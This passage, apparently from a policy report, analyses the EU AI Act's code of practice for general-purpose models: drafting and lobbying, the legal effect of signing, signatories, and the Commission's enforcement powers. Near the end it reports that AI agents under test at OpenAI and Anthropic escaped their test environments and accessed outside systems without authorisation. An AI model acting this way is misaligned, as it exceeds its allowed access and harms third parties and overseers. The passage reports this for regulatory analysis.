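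The AI Office also hired Wavestone, Intellera and the think tank CEPS as consultants to support the drafting. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services, and the largest technology companies were among CEPS's paying members. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, as Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025).

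Most of the consultants' work seems to have been administrative. The sensitive part was reviewing or summarising written comments for the drafters, because a slanted summary could obscure an argument. There is no evidence that this happened. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

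Access was most unequal at the end of the drafting. After comments closed on 30 March, the chairs worked on the final text in private. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accuses the Commission of giving a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Some of this access was fairly open. *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would show providers the final version on 2 July, one day before the closing plenary. An internal document seen by Euronews (2025) listed the "benefits of signing the Code" on the agenda of a workshop that week.

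Getting the finished text a day before others gives little influence over it. Access to unfinished versions during May and June would be far more serious, because other participants had already made their last comments and couldn't respond.

### Whether the result was good

Industry mainly objected that the drafts required more than the Act does. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Google and Microsoft made similar arguments in papers to member states. The US government also objected in a letter to the Commission in April 2025.

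The companies' objections to some details had merit. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't mention outside evaluators. The chairs replied that they had based the measure on their interpretation of Recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, and began printing the relevant legal text beside the commitments. Virkkunen was more conciliatory and promised that the Code would create no "extra burden".

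The general objection is weaker, because a code that only repeated the Act would not help a provider work out what "assess and mitigate" means. *The AI Act's GPAI Code* argues that a code can also include voluntary commitments beyond the legal minimum, as long as it is clear which commitments are voluntary.

One MEP later made the opposite complaint, that the Code requires too little. The Act requires providers to keep information on the energy they use to develop a model, and the MEP argued that the Code exempts them in some circumstances. The MEP asked the Commission to correct this, and the Commission replied that it could judge the Code only as a whole, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman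 opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026). The two complaints concern different provisions, so they can both be correct.

In the second draft, the chairs aimed to make measures specific enough for providers to know how to meet them, and robust against attempts to get round them. The final rules on testing models meet that standard reasonably well, but the rules on tiers meet it poorly because a provider can satisfy their formal conditions with a very lenient tier.

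Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code, which counts in its favour because a voluntary text achieves little if nobody signs it. But companies are also more likely to sign an undemanding text, so the signatures can't show that the chairs got the balance right.

### What the drafts reveal about influence

Google and Microsoft asked for a change on discrimination, and the next draft contained it. Their lobbying may have worked, but the chairs may instead have found the legal argument convincing, or the AI Office's lawyers may have made the same argument independently. The companies' identical wording proves that they coordinated or copied from a common source, but it doesn't show why the chairs made the change.

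The chairs' own notes are better evidence because they show a case where a comment clearly changed the text. The first draft required the report on each model to match what the company used for its internal decisions. Some respondents warned that this could lead legal departments to require strict approval before staff researched systemic risks, and the chairs removed the requirement. The chairs don't name these respondents in their notes, and the warning may well have been right.

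Judging influence fairly also requires counting the requests that failed. Corporate Europe Observatory focuses on what industry got, including much softer copyright rules in the third draft. Some companies wanted outside evaluation to be entirely voluntary but didn't get that. Meta refused to sign the final Code, which suggests it lost on something it cared about. Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of requests and results, so it isn't possible to say how often industry won compared with everyone else.

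Providers also had leverage that wouldn't appear in any lobbying paper, because the chairs knew the Code needed their signatures. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies didn't sign, so the drafters would give them just enough to win their signatures. The chairs could have softened a rule for this reason without anyone asking, and comparing drafts would then not reveal the companies' influence.

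The drafts can prove little about influence, as the removal of the unacceptable tier shows. The draft that Lexis+ summarised still had such a tier, so the chairs probably removed it between March and July, when outsiders could see least. Companies may have pressed for the change. The chairs may also have concluded that nobody could yet justify a particular limit, or simply cut the requirement while reducing the chapter from 16 commitments to ten. Pressure from companies would support the campaigners' account of the whole process, but the extracts they published from lobbying papers concern discrimination, copyright and the Code's general scope, and none mentions risk tiers.

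## What signing the Code does in law

The Code isn't law and nobody has to sign it, although companies lobbied hard over its wording. A provider that signs gains a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, and the Commission has promised to supervise signatories more lightly. Signing doesn't give a provider immunity or make its risk thresholds lawful. Several published summaries overstate the effect of signing, usually by borrowing terms that the Act uses for something else.

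### Reliance and presumption

Articles 53 and 55 bind every provider they cover, whether or not it signs the Code. Article 53(4) links the Code to the duties of all general-purpose model providers, and Article 55(2) to the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Both provisions work the same way in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. A provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows a European harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity" as far as the standard covers the duty. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

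If a provider has a presumption of compliance, the Commission must prove that it does not comply. A provider that relies on the Code offers its adherence as evidence, and the Commission decides how much weight to give it.

In the invented example of Provider B, the hacking tier started at a score of 80%. If a harmonised standard allowed that tier, the Commission would have to show that Provider B was breaking Article 55 despite following the standard. Under the Code, Provider B has to justify the tier, and the Commission can find its reasons unconvincing.

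The AI Act attaches a presumption of compliance only to standards, not to codes, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) draw the same distinction. Some summaries get this wrong. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, for example, describes adherence as giving signatories "a presumption of compliance with the AI Act". PYMNTS (2025) reported the point correctly when the guidelines came out.

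The clearest evidence that signing the Code creates no presumption of conformity is in Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and states that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A recital only explains a law, but this one leaves little doubt about what the legislature meant. The Code's own objectives, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That caveat alone wouldn't rule out a presumption, because a presumption can be rebutted and so isn't conclusive either.

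MediaLaws also calls the Code "voluntary yet legally-binding", which is misleading. A signatory that breaks a commitment has not automatically broken the Act, since it could still show that it met Article 55 in another way. But its position would be weak, because it told the Commission that it would comply by keeping that commitment. A signatory could also keep every commitment and still infringe Article 55.

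### What the Commission endorsed in August 2025

The Commission issued its opinion on the Code on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the Code was published and a day before providers' duties began to apply. At that time, Article 56(6) made the AI Office and the AI Board jointly responsible for assessing the Code. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the Board was to issue its own assessment. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* confirms that both bodies found the Code adequate.

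According to MediaLaws, the Commission compared the chapters with the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It found that the Safety and Security chapter gave adequate guidance on assessing and mitigating systemic risks before and after release. The chapter also covered evaluations, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents, with details in the appendices.

The Commission also checked the Code against Article 56, which requires clear objectives and attention to the interests of affected people. The chairs had dropped performance indicators, and the Commission accepted this because implementation was at an early stage and the participants had very different capacities. But it encouraged the participants to consider developing indicators later.

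All of this tested whether the Code covered each duty, as Article 56(6) requires. A code can cover the duty to mitigate systemic risk without setting a limit, because Article 55 doesn't set one. The Commission also couldn't have endorsed any provider's thresholds, since the Code includes none and the first companies were only just signing. OpenAI published the summary of its framework for the Code ten months later.

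The endorsement does give providers one useful argument. The Commission approved a text under which each provider defines its own tiers, so it would struggle to claim that Article 55 forbids this. It can still object that a particular tier starts too late or that the provider hasn't justified it. MediaLaws notes that the Code doesn't rule out enforcement or bind the Commission's interpretation of the Act.

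### The 2026 amendment and "general validity"

The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 56(6) in July 2026.

| | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses whether a code covers Articles 53 and 55 | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board" |
| Who publishes the assessment | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission |
| Who monitors whether a code achieves its objectives | The AI Office and the AI Board | The Commission and the AI Board |
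| Approval by implementing act, giving "general validity" | Possible | No longer possible |

Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" changes little, because the Act already treated the Office's acts as the Commission's. The AI Board lost more power, because it used to be a joint assessor and could presumably have blocked a finding of adequacy by refusing to join it. Now it only gives an opinion, which the Commission must take very seriously but need not follow. If a future version of the Code weakened the rules on tiers, the member states' representatives on the Board could object but not stop it.

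The Commission no longer has the power to give a code general validity. It could have done so by adopting an implementing act, a binding measure that puts a law into effect, after a vote in a committee of member-state representatives. Covington's *AI Office publishes final version of the Code of Practice* (2025) predicted that the Commission would take this step after finding the Code adequate. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* treated the endorsement itself as having given the Code general validity. But finding a code adequate and approving it by implementing act were separate steps, and the Commission's page on the Code mentions only the finding of adequacy.

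The Act never defined "general validity". It probably meant that the Code would have had the same official standing throughout the EU while remaining voluntary, rather than binding even providers that refused to sign. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers comply by other means, and Article 56(9) provides separately for common rules. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission describes those common rules, but not general validity, as applying to all providers. The GDPR uses the same phrase for codes of conduct that companies can choose not to join.

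Neither meaning would have produced a common threshold. If the Code had become binding on Meta, the company would have had to define risk tiers but could have chosen where they started.

Recital 41 explains that codes have so little legal effect that approving them by implementing act isn't strictly necessary. The amendment left a loose end, however. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still require alternative means from any provider that doesn't adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Read literally, this could catch even signatories. The recital provides the sensible answer, which is that providers can rely on a code once the Commission has assessed it as adequate. (It refers to Article 54(2), apparently a slip for Article 55(2).)

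The consolidated wording in the EU AI Act's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* shows that the Commission still has a separate power to write common rules, which could include risk limits. It can use this power if a code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judges the code inadequate. Neither condition is currently met.

The Commission could perhaps reassess the Code, since Article 56(6) requires it to keep monitoring, and use the power if it found the Code inadequate. A provider would argue that Parliament and the Council meant the power only for a code that failed at the start. The wording doesn't clearly favour either side, because the 2025 date could apply to both conditions or only to an unfinished code.

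### What a company gains by signing

Signing the Code creates no presumption of conformity, so the value of signing depends mostly on how the Commission treats signatories. In its guidelines, the Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and expects them to benefit from "increased trust" (European Commission, 2025).

A provider that doesn't sign has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. It also warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will understand less about how the provider complies.

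The Commission may also treat commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine under Article 101. Only commitments that the provider has implemented count, so signing alone doesn't qualify a provider for a reduction. The guidelines don't specify the size of the reduction, which the Commission decides according to the circumstances.

These benefits are real but not firmly guaranteed, because the Commission can amend or withdraw its guidelines. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported an expectation that signatories would face less scrutiny and smaller fines. There is no public record yet of a fine that would test whether signatories receive smaller ones.

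The Commission recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the whole Code, for more information about safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their risk assessment and safety practices afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The guidelines do not exempt signatories from such requests, and a serious incident is an obvious reason to make one.

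Commission officials can check fairly easily whether a provider applied the tiers in its framework, but judging whether those tiers are strict enough takes much more expertise. If the Commission's focus on adherence led officials to do mostly the easier check, a provider with lenient tiers would pass simply by following them. Focusing on adherence doesn't require this, because the Code also obliges providers to justify their tiers.

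Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to make application of the Code more consistent. It would be a natural place to compare tiers and work towards common ones. Membership could give companies some influence over how the Office interprets the Code, which non-members would have to seek in other ways.

### Signatories, xAI and Meta

Euronews reported about 26 signatories on 1 August 2025. On 9 September 2026, the Commission's page listed 22. Of these, 21 had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission doesn't explain on the page why its count differs from Euronews's, though it says some signatures take time to appear. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were still on the list.

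The large developers MiniMax, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list of signatories either, so they would be in the same legal position as Meta for any model with systemic risk that they place on the EU market.

| | Signatory of the whole Code | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Act apply to its models? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it shows compliance on systemic risk | The Code | The Code | Other adequate means |
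| How it shows compliance on transparency and copyright | The Code | Other adequate means | Other adequate means |
| Has it committed to define risk tiers? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Commitments that could reduce a fine | All three chapters | Safety and Security only | None |

xAI is therefore in the same position as Google or OpenAI on thresholds. The only benefits of signing it loses are those for the two chapters it left out. The guidelines would also allow a company to accept those two chapters and reject the one on systemic risk, but no company on the September list had done so.

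Meta's main arguments for refusing to sign, according to RPC's *Navigating the AI Act*, were that the Code creates legal uncertainty for developers and that some of its measures go beyond the Act. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, called this overreach.

The complaint about uncertainty is partly justified, but refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty. A signatory commits to keeping systemic risks "acceptable" without knowing what the Commission will accept, and it gets no presumption of conformity in return. Meta, which has not signed, still has to mitigate systemic risk under Article 55, which is even vaguer, and has to persuade the AI Office that its own approach is good enough.

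The second reason makes more sense as a ground for refusing. A company outside the Code has to meet only the Act, which doesn't mention risk tiers. Meta could, for example, set a limit on the estimated yearly probability of a catastrophe and use no capability tiers, which a signatory can't do for the four specified risks.

This freedom is probably smaller in practice than it looks. A gap analysis would immediately show that Meta had no tiers, and Meta would have to explain what it used instead. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers from the AI Office's first information requests that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If so, the Office is judging even companies that rejected the Code against it. A court would still have to judge Meta against Article 55 rather than the Code.

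Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal shows that a large American company could say no. But the prospect of more requests for information does put pressure on companies to sign, as the Commission clearly intends.

### Revising the Code

Article 56(8) requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate the review of codes "as appropriate", particularly as standards emerge, but sets no timetable. The chairs recommended a review every two years, which would put the first around July 2027, but the Commission doesn't have to follow that advice. MediaLaws expects that new threats, new capabilities or large-scale incidents could also prompt an update. The incidents that led to the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic might qualify. It is unclear whether the AI Office has begun a revision.

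A revision would probably need the companies' consent, because adherence is voluntary and the Commission couldn't easily hold signatories to a stricter text they had never accepted. If the next version required an unacceptable tier for every specified risk, some providers might decline to sign it and show compliance by other means, as Meta does. Its drafters would then face the same pressure to keep companies willing to sign as the chairs did in 2025.

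The Commission can partly avoid this problem by explaining the existing text. The report on Commitment 8 that it published on 28 October 2026 sets priorities for carrying out that commitment and includes a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk inside a company into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Some of the advice draws on practice in other safety-critical industries. A similar report on Measure 4.1 could contain reference tiers and explain what would justify departing from them, though it wouldn't be binding.

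### Replacement by a standard

A harmonised standard would eventually replace the Code, but the Commission has to request one first. The Omnibus added a duty to request standards "without undue delay", but only for the rules on high-risk AI systems. It is unclear whether the Commission has requested a standard for general-purpose models yet. If it made a request and the standards bodies delivered late or produced poor work, it could adopt common specifications itself under Article 41.

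Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let a provider rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published". A standard on protecting models against cyberattack could well appear years before one on acceptable risk, because cybersecurity is a more mature field. On a literal reading, publication of the cybersecurity standard would end reliance on the Code for every duty in Article 55. It would be more sensible to end reliance only for the duties the standard covers, since meeting a standard creates a presumption of conformity only for those duties, but the Act doesn't spell this out.

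Replacing the Code with a standard wouldn't necessarily make thresholds stricter. Providers that followed the standard would have a presumption of conformity, which signatories of the Code lack today. If the standard contained common tiers, providers would have to use them to get the presumption. But if it left the tiers to each provider, as the Code does, the presumption would make a lenient threshold harder for the Commission to challenge than it is now.

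## Who has the last word on a threshold

Until a standard replaces the Code, a provider can release a model without outside approval of its thresholds. The European Commission can overrule the provider after release, or before it in urgent cases, and the EU courts can review the Commission's decisions.

| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The provider | It must justify the threshold to the AI Office |
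| Judging whether a model has crossed it | The provider | Outside evaluators usually take part, and the AI Office can test the model itself |
| Deciding whether to release the model | The provider | It must first have found the risks acceptable |
| Overriding that decision | The Commission | It needs grounds in the AI Act, and the EU courts can review them |

The Commission is the only public body that can override a provider under the Act. Article 88 gives it exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. National market authorities can only ask the Commission to use these powers. The AI Office has to consult the AI Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board has no veto.

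The Commission's power applies to models, not to thresholds. It can demand safeguards or have a model taken off the market, but none of its enforcement powers lets it write a different tier into a provider's framework.

### What the AI Office receives, and when

Article 52 of the Act sets the first deadline in this table. The others come from the Code, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it.

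| What the AI Office receives | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model has crossed 10^25 FLOP, or will | Within two weeks of the provider knowing |
| The framework | Confirmed within four weeks of that notice and at least two weeks before release, then sent within five business days |
| The Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the provider sends an interim report |
| Updates to either document | Within five business days of confirmation |
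| First report on a serious incident | Two to 15 days after the provider learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm |

A provider must meet both deadlines for confirming its framework, so two weeks before release is only the latest possible date. If training takes a long time, the four-week limit could expire months earlier. But the leading signatories already have frameworks, so the timing of updates matters more for them.

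In the tightest case, a provider confirms its framework two weeks before release and takes the full five business days allowed to send it. The AI Office then has about a week to read the thresholds before release. The Model Report can arrive on the day of release, so the Office may have no time to read it beforehand.

A provider can delay the full report by up to 15 business days, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, containing its reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risk landscape. The interim report doesn't have to include test results, sample outputs or a description of the safeguards, so the AI Office can't check the provider's reasons against the evidence until the full report arrives.

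Only the good-faith condition in this sequence depends on the AI Office's opinion, and it affects when a document is due, not when the model is released. The AI Office doesn't have to reply to a framework or a Model Report. The provider doesn't have to wait for a reply, but it can't treat silence as approval.

A provider must give the AI Office its framework unredacted, but it may redact the Model Report where national security laws require it. This exception could matter most for nuclear and radiological risks. If an American company tested its model with classified material, US law might prevent it from showing the results to the AI Office.

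Governments have no right to be heard before a release. A provider only has to disclose whether outside actors, including governments, influence its decisions. It does this in general terms in its framework and for the particular model in the Model Report. The duty also covers governments outside Europe, so a provider whose home government had pressed it to hurry or delay a release would have to tell the AI Office, unless national security law prevented it.

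The AI Office can have more influence through guidance than through cases against individual signatories. Signatories must read the Code in accordance with the AI Office's guidance, so guidance on what "acceptable" means would affect every signatory's thresholds. Each provider would still choose its own tiers, and the courts could find that the AI Office had misread the Act.

### From a suspicion to an order

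Articles 90 to 93 of the Act set out the Commission's powers to investigate a model and intervene. These powers range from mild to severe, but the Commission doesn't have to use every one in turn.

A case can start with the European Commission's reading of a Model Report or with a tip. In August 2026, the Commission launched a channel for companies to report the provider of a model they build on, and a secure tool for whistleblowers inside AI companies.

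The Scientific Panel can also send a "qualified alert". Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for having systemic risk. The panel therefore has to identify a model and facts about it, and can't raise an alert merely because it thinks a provider's tier is too lenient.

The panel can't overrule a threshold, though its alerts and requests can make one harder to ignore. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act on the alert or close it. A third of the members can also ask the AI Office to request information from a provider, as long as this serves one of the panel's tasks. The AI Office must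 give reasons if it refuses, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents that a provider has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The Commission could use this power to obtain the evidence behind a threshold, such as the studies the provider relied on to start a tier at one score rather than a lower one.

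*Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the information it has gathered isn't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Office can bring in independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel. Through this evaluation, the Commission can replace a provider's judgement about a model's capabilities with its own.

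Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators' access can include the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, up to the level that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which would stop the company from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them. The AI Office's safety team has fewer than 40 people to do all this, so it will probably have to choose its cases.

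Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, but it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. The table follows the wording in the European Commission's *Article 93*.

| What the Commission can request | Condition, besides being "necessary and appropriate" |
|---|---|
| Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | None |
| Measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level |
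| Restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model | None |

The first row omits Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk, so the Commission can't use that provision to order a provider to adopt a stricter tier to comply with Article 55. It must first evaluate the model and find serious cause for concern, and can then request safeguards. The legislature may have wanted the Commission to have evidence about a particular model before interfering with a company's judgement of risk, or it may have left out the article number by mistake.

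No such condition applies to withdrawing a model, although withdrawal is much harsher. In practice, the EU's general principle of proportionality would make it hard for the Commission to withdraw a model without first considering whether safeguards would be enough.

Article 93 also allows a settlement. If a provider offers during a structured dialogue to take measures against a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behaviour to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

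A settlement with the provider is probably the Commission's best chance of getting the threshold itself changed. The provider could offer to require safeguards at a lower score, and the Commission could then hold it to that score. But the provider has to make the offer, so it would still be setting its own threshold, though under pressure. If the provider broke its promise, the Commission could reopen any fine proceedings it had closed.

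### Stopping a release in advance

The closest thing to a veto is in the 2026 implementing regulation, not in Articles 90 to 93. Article 5(3) of the regulation lets the European Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that on a first look at the evidence the provider appears to have broken the Act.

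To use this power to stop a release, the Commission would need evidence of an infringement beforehand, but the Model Report may not arrive until release day. The evidence would more likely come from a whistleblower, an incident or the provider's existing dialogue with the AI Office.

A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to keep a product off the market. The Commission adopted the regulation under provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fines, and this power looks like more than a procedural detail. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability, and that the regulation only lets it do so faster. There is no public sign yet that the Commission has used the power, so no court has had to decide whether it is valid.

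### Fines and the courts

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine for every offence it covers at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the relevant rules of the Act, mishandling a request for information, refusing a measure under Article 93, or denying access for an evaluation. Some commentaries give other figures. Christoph describes a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for failures over information and access, but Article 101 doesn't contain one.

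The 3% limit is higher than the €15 million limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Christoph estimates that it would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. For a small developer, the €15 million limit applies, and that could be more than the company earns in a year.

The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each step in an investigation restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court.

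The Court of Justice of the European Union has the last word on fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. Providers can also challenge other binding decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, under the ordinary rules of the EU treaties. In those cases, the court can annul the decision but can't replace it with its own.

If a case depended on what "acceptable" means, the judges would decide whether the Commission's interpretation was legally correct. They would probably defer more to the Commission on the science, because EU courts generally check whether it used reliable evidence and reasoned properly, without redoing a complex technical assessment. A provider would therefore find it harder to challenge the results of an AI Office evaluation than the Office's reading of the Act.

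### A lenient tier that the provider follows

In the earlier invented example, Provider B's hacking tier starts at a score of 80%. Suppose it releases a model that scores 61% and adds no extra safeguards, exactly as its framework allows. An official who checked only whether Provider B followed its framework would find nothing wrong.

The Commission would have to challenge the tier or its consequences. It could ask for the evidence behind the 80% figure and then evaluate the model. If the evaluation showed that amateurs could already carry out serious attacks with the model's help, the Commission could request safeguards. The 80% figure would remain in Provider B's framework, but the company would struggle to justify using it for its next model.

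A fine would be harder to impose, because Provider B could point out that the AI Office had received its framework months earlier and never objected. That would make negligence harder to prove, though it isn't a full defence, since silence isn't approval. The AI Office therefore has a good reason to object to weak tiers early, even though nothing obliges it to.

### A tier raised just before release

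Provider A's tier starts at 60% and its safety margin is 18 points, so it has to act once a model scores 42%. Its new model scores 45%. Suppose that two days before release, Provider A moves the start of the tier to 70%. It now has to act only once a model scores 52%, so it releases the new model without the safeguards.

The Code makes this move visible but may not prevent it. Provider A has to record how and why it changed the framework, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it, which could be after the release. The two-week rule is in the measure on creating a framework, and the measure on updates has no equivalent. Read literally, the Code allows a provider to change a tier the day before release.

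A better reading would apply the two-week rule to any change that affects the coming release. Otherwise, a provider could confirm a strict framework in time and then relax it. The Code supports this reading because it requires signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose. The AI Office could settle this in guidance.

Some late changes would be justified. Provider A might have discovered that the test questions had leaked into the training data and inflated its 45% score, although the natural remedy would be a new test rather than a higher tier. If only the model's score had changed, the record of changes would be strong evidence against Provider A and could help the Commission show that the company acted intentionally. But by then, customers would most likely already be using the model.

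### A justification the AI Office rejects

If the AI Office finds the reasons in a Model Report unconvincing, its view has no automatic effect. The Code has no step at which the AI Office accepts or refuses a report, so the model stays on the market while the AI Office and the provider argue.

If the provider and the Commission disagree about what the model can do, an evaluation could settle the matter. It is harder to resolve a case where both accept the same estimate of harm but only the provider considers it tolerable. To request safeguards, the Commission would have to explain why that level of risk raises serious concern, and so identify a level of risk as too high for the first time. Other providers would read the decision closely, and that level could become a common limit in practice even though neither the Act nor the Code contains one.

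The provider could challenge the decision in court, where judges would have to interpret the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk. But both sides have reasons to avoid this, since the provider risks a large fine and bad publicity, and the Commission risks a judgment that narrows its powers. If they settle through binding commitments, only that provider has to change its behaviour, and the meaning of "acceptable" remains undecided for other providers.

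### A model used only inside the company

Suppose a provider trains a very capable model and uses it for a year to speed up its own AI research, without releasing it. The Code covers this at least in part. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may develop or use a model only if it has found the model's risks acceptable, and the recitals cover development before a model reaches the market.

The reporting rules are much weaker for such a model. The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so one that never does may never have its own report. The AI Office would probably know the model exists, because the provider must give notice when it expects a model to cross 10^25 FLOP. The Office might also learn something from reports on the provider's other models, which must describe in general terms how the provider plans to develop them over the next six months, including with the help of other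 AI models. But it wouldn't routinely see why the provider judged the internal model's risks acceptable.

The Commission's strongest measures would also achieve little against a model that a company uses only internally. The Act, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity. An internal model hasn't been made available, so the Commission has nothing to withdraw or recall. An interim order could keep the model off the market but wouldn't stop the company from using it.

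The Commission could still request information about such a model, evaluate it and request safeguards. The basis would be Recital 97 of the Act, which exempts some purely internal uses from the rules on general-purpose models but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company could object that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before release.

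The Commission can therefore intervene over internal use, but it may not learn of a problem in time. This matters most for loss of control, because a model could cause that kind of harm even if it has no customers.

### Dialogue first, then formal requests

Since 2025, the AI Office has supervised providers mainly through "technical compliance dialogues" on how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission called these dialogues the first tool of choice and expected them to continue, or even intensify, after August 2026. The Commission reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

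Talks between the AI Office and providers could be a good way to improve thresholds, since officials can question a tier before release and a provider can change it without admitting fault. But the talks are private, and no public record seems to show whether the AI Office has ever objected to a tier or whether a provider has changed one as a result.

According to Mätzler, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". Two days later, in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models, but she didn't name them. Others didn't get a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

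The Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright.

Risk tiers don't appear in these public descriptions. Officials may have covered them in the dialogues or started with practices that are easier to check. Either way, the first use of the powers seems to have concerned how providers protect and monitor their models more than how much risk they accept.

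According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request if a company doesn't answer the first, and can fine the company if it ignores the second. Article 101 doesn't require a second request, so this step looks like the Commission's choice.

### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got out of their test environments and accessed outside organisations' systems without authorisation. The Commission was discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply the next day.

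Both companies voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites an earlier Euronews report for this. So far the Commission has followed its stated approach, starting with talks and using formal powers when the answers were insufficient.

### Does the Act cover a model under test?

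Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The lawyers who doubt it rely on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

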